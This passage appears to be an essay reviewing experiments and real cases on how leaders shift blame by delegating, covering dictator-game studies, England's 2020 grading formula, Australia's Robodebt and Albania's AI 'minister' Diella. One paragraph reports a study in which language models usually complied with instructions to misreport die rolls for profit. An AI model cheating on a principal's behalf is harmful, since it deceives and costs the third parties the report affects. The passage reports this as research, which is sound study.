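Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, added punishment. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with a dictator, a possible delegate and two receivers. The fair choice gave each player 5 points, worth 3 Swiss francs each. The unfair choice gave the dictator and the delegate 9 points each and left each receiver with 1. The dictator could pick either division or pass the choice to the delegate, who could not refuse it. One receiver, drawn at random, could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the other players. Receivers stated in advance what they would do in each situation.

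The main version had 144 participants. Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from dictators who made the unfair choice themselves. When a delegate made the unfair choice instead, they took 1.31 points from the dictator and 3.96 from the delegate. Delegating removed about 69% of the dictator's punishment, even though he could have guaranteed the fair division. The 1.31 points he still lost are a small-scale example of residual blame. When the delegate chose fairly, receivers took only 0.24 points from the dictator, although he had taken the same risk with their money.

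Some dictators evidently expected this. When receivers could punish, 20 of 36 dictators (56%) delegated, compared with 6 of 35 (17%) when receivers could not. This is unusually good evidence of motive because the delegate knew nothing that the dictator didn't, and the choice took no effort. A need for expertise or time therefore can't explain the difference, though it might in a real ministry.

Dictators also earned more by delegating. Eight of the 20 delegates (40%) made the unfair choice. After punishment, a dictator who delegated kept 9 − 1.31 = 7.69 points if the delegate was unfair and 5 − 0.24 = 4.76 if the delegate was fair, for an average of 0.4 × 7.69 + 0.6 × 4.76 = 5.93 points. Dictators who made the choice themselves could expect 4.80 points if they chose fairly and 4.73 if they chose unfairly. If receivers' behaviour stayed the same, delegating would have earned dictators more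 than choosing fairly themselves even if only one delegate in fifty was unfair.

Bartling and Fischbacher had another 96 people play the game for ten rounds, and even with practice the receivers kept sparing dictators who delegated. The dictators learned to delegate more often, going from 53% of decisions in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. But the groups changed every round, so no receiver could learn that a particular dictator always delegated to avoid blame, as voters might learn about a president.

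Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed measuring each player's responsibility by how much his action raised the probability of the unfair outcome. In the main version, 14 of the 36 groups ended with the unfair division, so a receiver who knew how people usually behave would put its probability at 39% before anyone had acted. Delegating raised this to 40%, the proportion of delegates who chose unfairly. The delegate's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. The dictator caused about 1 point of the 61-point increase, so he bears roughly 2% of the responsibility.

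Receivers punished the dictator more than this measure predicted. About a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from him. In another version, with 144 new participants, the dictator could not make the unfair choice himself and had to delegate if he wanted it. His calculated share rose to 29%, while 35% of the points receivers took came from him. The measure therefore underestimates how much receivers punish dictators, but it still predicted punishment better than theories based only on the outcome or on the players' intentions.

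If people judge officials similarly, a leader gets more cover from a body whose decision is hard to predict. When everyone knows that a board will say no, delegating to it raises the probability of a refusal to 100%, so the leader would probably bear all the blame.

### Delegates who could not be fair

Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman tested that extreme case in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), with 236 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The fair division gave each of the four players $5. The unfair ones gave the dictator and the delegate $9 each, one receiver $2 and the other receiver nothing. A delegate could choose only which receiver got the $2, like a panel told by a minister to close one of two hospitals and left to choose which.

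The delegates in this experiment had not volunteered for the role and had no fair option. A dictator who delegated therefore made an unfair division certain, and was fully responsible for it by Bartling and Fischbacher's measure. But receivers took less from dictators who delegated ($1.92) than from those who chose an unfair division directly ($2.58). They also took more from the delegate when the delegate had chosen the division ($1.72) than when the dictator had ($0.95).

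In a second version, the delegate could only press a button that made a computer pick one of the two unfair divisions. The dictator's losses fell by a similar proportion, from $2.17 to $1.64, but the delegate's losses hardly changed. This version had only 32 receivers, so the fall in the dictator's losses is less certain. If it is real, a leader can escape some blame without it moving to anyone else.

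Bartling and Fischbacher had also let some dictators delegate to a computerised die. The 132 participants in this version knew that the die had a 40% chance of producing the unfair choice. The table compares what the dictators lost in each case.

| Delegate | Dictator's loss after choosing the unfair division | Dictator's loss after delegating | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person free to be fair (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.27 points | 1.31 points | 69% |
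| The same, over ten rounds (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 3.43 points | 0.86 points | 75% |
| Die (Bartling and Fischbacher) | 4.64 points | 2.98 points | 36% |
| Person with only unfair options (Oexl and Grossman) | $2.58 | $1.92 | 26% |
| Person who starts a random draw between unfair options (Oexl and Grossman) | $2.17 | $1.64 | 24% |

The experiments differed in other ways besides the delegate, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but a delegate with a real choice protected the dictator more than twice as well as one without. This fits quite well with Williamson's argument about Arab rulers, that sharing power reduces blame when the other person has real influence. The last two rows suggest that even a sham delegation may protect the dictator a little.

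Lucas Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, reached a similar result in a game where an observer could punish only the dictator. Observers punished dictators less for taking all the money through an intermediary, who was left with nothing to share, than for simply keeping it. Since the punishment could not shift to the intermediary, the dictator's distance from the recipient seems to have been enough to reduce it.

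Oexl and Grossman's dictators did not make much use of this advantage. About as many chose an unfair division directly as delegated, and those who expected delegation to reduce their punishment were not significantly more likely to delegate. Oexl and Grossman suggest that getting someone else to do the harm may have felt wrong to the dictators. Together with the Zurich results, this suggests that escaping blame is a strong motive for delegating when the delegate might really decide otherwise, but a weaker one when the delegation is obviously a pretence. Politicians may be more willing to delegate in such cases than these Californian students, because they have fewer qualms or more experience.

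Hill (2015) points out in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* that the researchers in all these games assume, without asking, that receivers find an unequal division blameworthy. Hill instead gave people short accounts of Congress handing policy to a government agency and asked them to rate how much blame each deserved. Even when the agency had no real power to change the result, participants blamed Congress significantly less than when it had brought about the same result directly.

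Hill's experiment is closer to politics than the games, and it measures blame directly. It also fits Fiorina's suspicion that legislators can gain from an agency even if they have already decided what it will do. But the participants had nothing at stake, and they read about the agency in the accounts they were given. A voter whose bill has gone up may never learn that an agency was involved, or may first hear about it from the politician's opponent.

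### Potholes in an invented English town

James, Jilke and colleagues (2016), in *Citizens' Blame of Politicians for Public Service Failure*, studied a more ordinary failure, damaged roads. They asked 1,000 people in England to imagine living in Normaltown, where elected politicians used taxes to pay for road maintenance. Participants looked at three photographs of badly damaged streets and rated their quality at about 9 out of 100. Each then read one of four statements, supposedly from the council's website, about who managed the work. Finally, they scored how much the politicians were to blame for things such as the road surfaces and the maintenance budget, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely).

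| What participants read | Average blame of politicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing about who managed the work | 75.4 |
| Politicians managed it | 80.6 |
| A unit inside the council managed it | 76.4 |
| A private company managed it under contract | 77.9 |

People who read that the council's own unit managed the work blamed politicians 4.2 points less than people who read that politicians managed it, with a margin of error that puts the difference between 0.5 and 7.8 points. People who read about the contractor blamed politicians 2.7 points less, but that difference could be due to chance. James and colleagues conclude that politicians can protect themselves by pointing to public managers but not to a private firm. They suggest that many English people distrust private companies in public services and blame politicians for hiring them.

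That conclusion is too strong. The gap between the unit and the contractor was only 1.5 points, which could also have been chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that one protects politicians better than the other. It gives better evidence that visible involvement increases blame. Reading that politicians managed the work raised blame by 5.2 points compared with reading nothing.

Delegation also reduced blame far less here than in the laboratory, by about 5% compared with 69% in Zurich. No arrangement brought blame below the level among people who had read nothing about management. The two scales measure different things, but part of the difference probably comes from the control the politicians kept. Zurich's dictators gave away the whole decision, while Normaltown's politicians still controlled the money and had chosen who would manage the roads, so residents could reasonably blame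 them for both.

A much larger replication found that contracting out to a private company did reduce blame. *A cross-cultural replication of "citizens' blame of politicians for public service failure"* (Walker, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the original Western setting and in Hong Kong and South Korea. The original experiment was too small to rule this effect out, as its results were compatible with anything from a reduction of about 6 points to an increase of about 1. The effects were typically weaker in Hong Kong and South Korea, as Walker and colleagues had expected because of cultural differences.

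Lee and Kim (2024), in *Where Do Citizens Place Blame for Service Delivery Failure?*, found a similar effect among more than 1,500 Americans. Participants blamed public bodies less for a failed service when government had provided it in partnership with a private company than when it had done so alone. Letting citizens help design a service also reduced blame, but only if government ran the service alone. Perhaps people who have already shifted some blame to a company see less reason to excuse the government further.

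Blame can also move up the chain. *Decoding blame and accountability* reports a nationally representative survey experiment and a study of online discussion about projects that several organisations shared. When a project failed, people tended to blame the organisations above the front-line one directly involved, even when each organisation's role was clearly described. This was partly because people already disliked international charities, so an organisation's reputation may matter as much as its place in the chain. Delegating may therefore protect a distrusted leader less than a popular one, even though the distrusted leader needs more protection.

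### Machines as delegates

In the Zurich experiment, a die, which is about the simplest possible machine delegate, protected dictators only about half as well as a person did. It makes little sense to resent a die the way people can resent a greedy delegate. On that evidence, an official should prefer to delegate to a person.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found the reverse in *Hiding behind machines*, a laboratory experiment in which a delegate's performance could harm someone else. After a bad outcome, people who had delegated to a machine escaped punishment more easily than people who had delegated to another person. An earlier version of the paper, *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), warns that companies may be able to hide behind algorithms whatever ethicists say, and that the law may have to hold companies and individuals liable.

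The experiments may disagree because their tasks differ. Handing a decision to a die with a known 40% chance of harm is plainly a gamble with other people's money. Giving a task to a machine can look like a sensible attempt to get it done well, and its failure can look like bad luck. If so, officials would get more cover from a system that people think is competent, and less once its errors are well known.

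Officials often take advice from a machine but make the final decision themselves. *The algorithm let them do it* tests this in scenarios about courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare where the outcome suggested bias. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed. AI advice reduced responsibility about as much as human advice did, although participants expected the AI to be less accurate in these fields. An official might therefore gain political cover even from a system that the public doesn't particularly trust.

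The evidence from courts is mixed, however. Critics have worried that judges will follow algorithms too readily, because a judge who departs from a recommendation and turns out to be wrong may face extra punishment. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested such worries in two experiments on three representative American samples. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards, and found no support for the hypothesised effect. Blame may be harder to shift from judges because people expect them to exercise judgment and can see who passed the sentence.

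Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that people's blame of an AI system, its developers and its users did not depend on whether the system could explain its decisions. People blamed designers and users more when they thought the decision was unfair or harmful, but this had little or no effect on how much they blamed the machine. Their blame of the machine depended on whether they thought blaming a machine was a suitable response. An official who blames an algorithm, as ministers in England did over exam grades in 2020, may therefore be blaming something that many people don't think they can blame. Their anger may fade, or it may return to whoever chose the algorithm.

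These studies concern how other people judge the delegator, but delegating to a machine may also make the delegator feel less guilty. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) examines this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for a higher number, so they could gain by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

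Other participants had a machine do the reporting, and how they instructed it made a large difference. Some had to write explicit rules, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", and about three quarters stayed honest. Others only set a goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, and left the machine to work out what to report. More than 84% of this group cheated at least to some extent. Many participants seem to have been unwilling to spell out a lie, even though they wanted the money.

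The same thing could happen in a government office. A minister who would never write "reject valid claims" might tell a system to cut spending on claims by a tenth. He would avoid giving an instruction that a journalist could later quote, and perhaps also avoid admitting to himself what he was asking for. Köbis and colleagues did not measure public blame, so we can't tell from their experiments whether voters would be more forgiving of the vaguer instruction.

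The researchers also compared human delegates with language models that received written instructions. People asked to cheat fully did so less than half the time, while the models usually complied. The models cheated less when given rules against it, and a specific ban on dishonest reporting in the task usually worked best, but they still sometimes cheated. Companies have since replaced the models in the study, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the exact rates are out of date. The comparison still matters for designing delegates because a human clerk's reluctance to cheat has protected other people from a dishonest superior, and a law-following AI would have to be designed to provide that protection.

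### Messengers and refused allies

A leader may keep the decision and delegate only the announcement. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame?*, tested this with a dictator game in which either the decision-maker or a spokesperson told the recipients what they would get. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the message. Delegating the announcement can therefore leave a leader worse off than giving the bad news himself.

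Blaming others after the event may not work well either. In survey experiments by Miller and Reeves (2021), elected executives who accepted responsibility for a crisis kept more public support than those who shifted it to others. Like Hood and colleagues' study of four heads of government, these experiments give leaders a reason to arrange responsibility in advance. A leader gets the most protection when somebody else makes the decision beforehand and appears free to decide either way. He loses some of that protection when people can see him managing the work, and he gains little by involving somebody else after he has decided.

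An agency's independence may also make people more willing to accept its decisions. In the experiments in *Legitimizing Agencies*, Americans read about a government policy and judged whether it was legitimate. The descriptions varied in who had made the policy and how. People were more likely to see it as legitimate when experts insulated from politics had made the decision. This is different from excusing the politician, because someone may accept that an agency had the right to refuse him and still blame the senator who created it.

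Almost all of this research measures the reactions of strangers or the general public, and none of the experiments described here involved an ally asking for a favour. The receivers in the dictator games are the closest to that situation. Like a disappointed donor, they lost something themselves and knew exactly what the dictator could have done for them. They still took less from dictators who delegated, even when the delegate had no fair option. This is some reason to think that "the board turned you down" can reduce blame from a well-informed person as well as from an inattentive voter.

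In other ways the receivers are poor substitutes for allies. They didn't know who the dictator was, had never done him a favour and would probably never deal with him again. A donor who has backed a governor for twenty years may think his loyalty entitles him to more than a referral to a board, and resent the delegation itself. The dictators also couldn't override the delegate, as many governors can.

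A closer test would pair people who had already done each other favours and have one ask the other for money. Either the partner or a fixed rule would refuse, and half of those refused by the rule would learn that their partner could have overruled it. The researchers would then record who kept helping their partner. If the people who knew about the override stopped helping as often as those refused by their partner, a board's refusal would be a poor excuse for any leader known to have the power to overrule it.

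## Exam grades in England and welfare debts in Australia

Experiments have not shown whether voters would let a government blame an algorithm for real losses. Some evidence comes from England, where a formula graded students in 2020, and from Australia, where another calculated welfare debts from 2015 to 2019.

### How the formula graded students

In March 2020 Gavin Williamson, England's education secretary (not the political scientist who studied Jordan), cancelled the summer exams because of the coronavirus. Universities choose students by their A-levels, the exams taken at 18, so the government still needed grades. Ofqual, the independent exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

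The teachers' predicted grades were generous and would have raised the share of A-level results at B or above from 51.1% to 65% in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would do on a good day. For most classes, Ofqual therefore used the teachers' ranking of their students instead of the predicted grades.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) works through the example of a school with 35 students in one subject. In the previous three years 89 students had taken it there, and 6 of them, or 6.7%, had earned the top grade, A\*. The formula adjusts that share in case this year's students are stronger or weaker than their predecessors:

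new share = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the school's past share of the grade. q is the share expected for this year's students, based on their earlier exam results and the national pattern, and p is the same figure for the school's past students. r is the proportion of students whose earlier results Ofqual could find (31 of this year's 35), so the adjustment is smaller when many results are missing. For an A\*, the new share is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%. That is 2.8 of the 35 students, which rounds to three, so the top three in the teachers' ranking get an A\*. The other grades are worked out in the same way.

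| Grade | Past students (of 89) | Students in 2020 (of 35) | Places in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A\* | 6 | 3 | 1–3 |
| A | 11 | 5 | 4–8 |
| B | 21 | 9 | 9–17 |
| C | 28 | 11 | 18–28 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 29–32 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 33–34 |
| Fail | 4 | 1 | 35 |

The student in last place fails because some of the school's earlier students failed, even if the teachers expected the whole class to pass. (A final step moved the grade boundaries to get the national totals right, which could still shift students near a boundary.)

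A brilliant student at a school with poor past results could easily get too low a grade. Ofqual knew this, estimated that it affected about 0.2% of grades, and relied on appeals to correct them. The formula also did not work for very small classes, so Ofqual gave more weight in those classes to teachers' grades, which were generous. This helped private schools, which have many small classes. Ofqual defended this by saying that private schools would have had an even larger advantage if everyone had received the teachers' grades.

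### What the minister had asked for

Ofqual designed the formula, but the government had set its aim. On 31 March Williamson (2020), in *Direction under S 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, told the regulator to standardise grades across schools and to ensure, as far as possible, that their distribution followed "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual tested about a dozen methods and chose one that used each school's past results, which Williamson had not told it to do. Its chair, Roger Taylor, accepted in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) that the design was entirely Ofqual's decision.

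The minister's instruction nevertheless made mass disappointment almost certain. Teachers had put 65% of grades at B or above, and the previous year's figure was about 51%. Returning to that figure meant pushing about 14 grades in every 100 below a B, in addition to the drops from A to B or from C to D. A different formula would have disappointed different students, but probably not many fewer.

Ofqual could perhaps have refused Gavin Williamson's direction. He told the House of Commons Education Committee that the regulator had to take account of it but did not have to follow it. Taylor thought Ofqual had to carry out the policy unless it contradicted its legal duties. In a written statement, Ofqual (2020) conceded that it could have rejected the direction, but said it had decided that following it was best for students. Its first advice had been to hold the exams with students sitting further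 apart.

### The reversal

Scotland had used a similar system and abandoned it on 11 August after an outcry. The next day, hours before England's A-level results came out, Gavin Williamson announced that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual had warned him that it could not be confident this would produce trustworthy grades.

The formula lowered about 40% of A-level results, according to HuffPost UK's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair*. Most fell by only one grade, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. Students protested outside the education department in London. Compared with teachers' grades, the formula cut the share of results at grade C or above by 10.4 percentage points for poorer students and 8.3 points for richer students. Ofqual replied that the final gaps between groups were much the same as in earlier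 years.

On Saturday 15 August Ofqual published its rules for mock-exam appeals, which the minister's office had approved. That evening the minister telephoned to ask for more generous rules, under which a mock result could count even if it was higher than the teacher's grade. Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock that night, and Ofqual removed the published rules from its website. On Sunday the board decided that using the teachers' grades was the only orderly way out. The government announced the change on Monday, four days after results day, and let students keep the formula's grade if it was higher.

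Gavin Williamson later suggested to MPs that independent regulation might exist "to stop politicians wanting to push for the most generous settlement". This is close to the strategy Weaver called "Stop me before I kill again". In March Williamson had asked the regulator to hold grades down, and in August he asked it by phone to be more generous. The regulator resisted him on the details of appeals, but neither could defend the original policy once students knew their grades.

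The reversal also put later applicants at a disadvantage. Stacey (2020) reported in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* that the share of A-levels graded A or A\* rose by 13 percentage points on the previous year. Later applicants had to compete with the students who received these grades for some of the same places. Few of these applicants could know that they had lost anything, as with the NHS patients who lose when money goes to an expensive drug.

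### The "mutant algorithm"

On 26 August the prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm". The phrase suggests that the formula had changed into something nobody intended, but Ofqual said that it had worked exactly as intended and that the public would not accept the results. Kevin Courtney, who led the largest teaching union, called the remark "brazen", according to PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020).

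Two officials lost their posts that week. Sally Collier, the head of Ofqual, resigned, and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, denied forcing her out, The London Economic reported. The department then announced that its most senior civil servant, Jonathan Slater, would leave because Johnson had concluded that it needed "fresh official leadership", according to The Canary. Williamson kept his post for another year, until Johnson dropped him in a September 2021 reshuffle.

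It is unclear how much the algorithm helped the minister. Johnson's critics pointed out at once that it had followed government instructions, and the minister might have stayed in office anyway because Johnson wanted to keep him. The regulator was also a better excuse than the formula. In the House of Commons on 1 September, he attributed the system to "the independent regulator Ofqual", and two weeks later he told MPs that ministers normally saw no results until shortly before students did. That was broadly true, but he already knew what he had asked for.

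### How averaging produced debts in Australia

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the government reduces their payments accordingly. In 2015 it began looking for people who had under-reported, using a largely automated system that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how it worked. The system obtained a person's annual income from the tax office, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that they had not hidden income. The government demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

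Suppose a woman is out of work for half the year. She claims benefits for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Then she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight, so the system counts $1,000 of unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (a simplified version of the real rules), she appears to have been overpaid by $450 each fortnight. The government asks her for 13 × $450 = $5,850, although she owes nothing.

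Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It is least accurate for people who move in and out of work, and they are especially likely to need unemployment benefits. The government also went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people had to look for payslips from employers they had left years before.

Lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, authorised work on the plan in February 2015, and a cabinet committee approved it in March. The proposal the committee saw mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

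By the end of 2016 critics were attacking the system as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The government paused it in January 2017. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found that the system complied with the law, and the government resumed it. It stopped only in late 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the averaging were unlawful and the Federal Court ruled against it. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts based on averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June.

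The scheme had wrongly taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *‘Freight train of misery’* (2023). Some of the people it pursued went without food or took their own lives. In 2020 the government settled a class action for A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts.

### The Royal Commission and after

The Labor Party promised a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers to demand evidence, and set one up after winning the 2022 election. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her July 2023 report, and criticised several ministers as well as officials.

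Morrison's department told him early in 2015 that the plan might need new legislation. The warning then disappeared from the proposal, though the plan had not changed. Holmes found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why, but also accepted that Morrison's department should have advised him of the possible legal problems. Morrison rejected the finding, as reported in The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023).

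The report also said the government had defended the scheme with a "constant misrepresentation" that nothing had changed in how it assessed income or calculated debts. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* records Shorten, a Labor minister, reading out this passage from the report. Holmes also found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, according to extracts on the blog North Coast Voices.

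A separate public service investigation found that 12 current and former officials had broken their code of conduct 97 times, as SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reported. Kathryn Campbell, the former head of the Department of Human Services, was responsible for 12 of these breaches, including failing to ensure that anyone sought legal advice about the scheme.

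In a sealed chapter, Holmes had referred Morrison and five officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission initially declined to investigate them, but began an investigation in 2025. In March 2026 it found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. It referred nobody for prosecution, because some of the main admissions would have been inadmissible in a criminal court.

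The Anti-Corruption Commission blamed departmental shortcomings for Morrison's failure to spot the misleading advice, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Morrison (2026) claimed vindication in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. He could fairly say he had not acted corruptly, but the finding does not clear him of all Holmes's criticism, because a minister can neglect to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

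Victims' lawyers had meanwhile appealed against the first settlement, which included only about $112 million in compensation. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million. About 125,000 people will share it, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of $3,800 each. The law firm handling the payments expected to start them before the end of the year.

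### Why ministers faced more blame in Australia

English students received their grades on the same morning, knew roughly what their teachers had predicted, and could compare results with their friends. Robodebt's letters arrived over several years, and each recipient might have thought the mistake was their own. This probably explains why England dropped its formula four days after A-level results day, while Australia kept using its formula for four years. This difference in timing also affected who took the blame later, because England's quick reversal repaired much of the harm and left fewer people demanding an inquiry.

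The Australian courts mattered too. A formula can be unpopular without anyone having broken a rule, but once the government had lost in court, people asked who had known that the scheme was unlawful. After the government changed, the new ministers had good reason to investigate what their rivals had done. In England, by contrast, the Conservatives stayed in power until 2024.

The two inquiries also had very different access to evidence. The Australian government gave the Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). When MPs asked Gavin Williamson whether he would release a briefing written for the prime minister's staff about the grades, he said it probably would not be included.

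Publishing the instructions for a formula does not seem to be enough to stop leaders from using it as cover. The government published its direction to Ofqual on 3 April 2020, more than four months before the results, and Johnson still blamed the algorithm. In the spring, keeping grades similar to previous years had sounded reasonable, and 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation supported its aims for standardising them. The Education Committee asked Ofqual in July to publish the formula itself immediately, but Ofqual waited until results day, according to Robert Halfon, the committee's chair. Anyone who read the direction could have worked out that many students would lose a grade, but no student could tell that he or she would be one of them.

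In Australia, too, critics publicly attacked the averaging three years before it ended. The 2014 legal advice damaged the government's defence more, because it showed that officials had known of the problem before the scheme began.

Neither formula gave ministers much protection by itself. An algorithm cannot resign, so both governments ended up relying on the people who had designed or run the formulas to take blame. In England the head of the regulator and the top civil servant left while the minister stayed. In Australia the Royal Commission put the blame back on ministers, but its only findings of corruption were against two officials, and Morrison's best defence was that his department had not told him enough.

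## Albania's AI minister for public procurement

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister since 2013, gave the title of minister to a chatbot called Diella and said it would rid public tenders of corruption. In a tender, the state invites firms to bid for a contract and is supposed to choose the best offer, but an official can make a friend rich by choosing a worse one. Rama promoted an algorithm in advance as a defence against this favouritism, whereas Boris Johnson blamed one after its results had caused an outcry.

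Rama was unusually open about the pressure that comes from family ties. In January 2026 he called Albania "a country of cousins" where it is not easy to be completely fair, according to Koha's *Albania created "Diella" to fight corruption*, which summarises a New York Times article. He had earlier pointed out that Diella has no cousins. But he also called the chatbot his daughter and said she was "very loyal to her father", as Nicole Anliker reported in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung. He was probably joking, since he later announced that Diella was "pregnant with 83 children", meaning digital assistants for members of parliament. Still, a businessman who had just lost a contract might take the remark about loyalty seriously and conclude that Rama controlled the system.

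### From chatbot to minister

The government launched the chatbot Diella in January 2025 on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents and services. At first Diella answered questions about how to use the site. A few months later it gained a voice and an avatar, a woman in the traditional dress of northern Albania. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with Microsoft. According to anticor.world (2025), it uses Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's paid service for accessing OpenAI's models. The actress Anila Bisha, who provided the face and voice, has sued the government, saying she agreed to appear only as the website's assistant. The government rejects her claim.

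*Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reported that Diella had helped users with about a million inquiries and documents by September 2025. This may already have reduced petty corruption, because people who apply online don't have to deal with a clerk who can ask for money to shorten the queue. But handling a request for a birth certificate requires little judgment, since the applicant is either entitled to one or not. Procurement requires more. Someone comparing two bids to build a hospital, for example, has to weigh a lower price against the builder's lack of experience.

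Rama announced Diella's promotion to minister on 11 September 2025 at an assembly of his Socialist Party. Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes its main task as assessing every bid independently and objectively. Anticor.world described a larger role, in which the system would choose the winners of all public tenders. Rama said Albania would become a country where "public tenders are 100% free of corruption".

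Much less changed legally, because Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains. Diella was not on the list of ministers that the president approved on 15 September. The decree instead made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The government's website nevertheless lists Diella as a member of the cabinet.

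On 18 September Rama showed parliament a three-minute speech by the avatar, which said, "I am not here to replace people but to help them". This was a smaller role than the one Rama had announced a week earlier. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes.

### What exists so far

Diella does not appear to have evaluated a single tender, and there is no report of it rejecting a firm. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had made any decisions. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its work on tenders as future work.

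The clearest evidence is a speech Rama gave on 17 November 2026, which the Media and Information Agency, the government's press office, published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Fourteen months after making Diella a minister, he said that it was still being prepared for its tasks. He also said that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system.

He said Diella will draw on more than 40 public registers to keep a file on each business, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before they can bid. It will also oversee how officials write technical specifications, work out the maximum price and compare the offers. A second avatar, called Gjon, will soon take on some procurement work. But people will make the decisions, which is a large retreat from the 2025 announcement, though a sensible one if the government doesn't yet trust the system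 to choose.

According to Koha, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote in December 2025 that the AI ministry had made decisions on tenders more efficient and impartial. This seems doubtful because Rama said almost a year later that the government was only about to build the procurement system. The experts may have been describing what the government expected.

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aims to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of "next year", according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. The announcement is undated, but "next year" is probably 2027, since any earlier deadline would have passed before the work began. Ibrahimaj was speaking when the Central Purchasing Operator, a state body that buys for ministries, signed a six-month agreement for technical help from UNOPS, a United Nations agency that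 advises governments on procurement.

The government has published little about how Diella would judge a bid. DW reported that officials gave no details of its training data, code or human supervision during its first month as a minister. About six months after the appointment, Anliker found that the code was still not public and that nobody outside the government knew what criteria the system would use. Ofqual, by contrast, published its formula on the day students got their grades. The Albanian government has promised that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but as of August 2026 it had not fully explained how the system would oversee tenders.

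### The case against the agency's leaders

AKSHI runs Diella along with most of the state's other digital services, and reports directly to the prime minister. On 16 December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, announced a case against the agency's leaders. Its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy went under house arrest. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reported eight suspects in all. Prosecutors accused two of them, the businessmen Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, of creating a criminal group to manipulate AKSHI's tenders, partly through violence and hostage-taking. Both men initially escaped arrest.

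In August 2026 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported more details, which IntelliNews summarised. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for the group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The investigation has led to orders to seize more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death in 2025 to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The tenders in the case did not include Diella's development.

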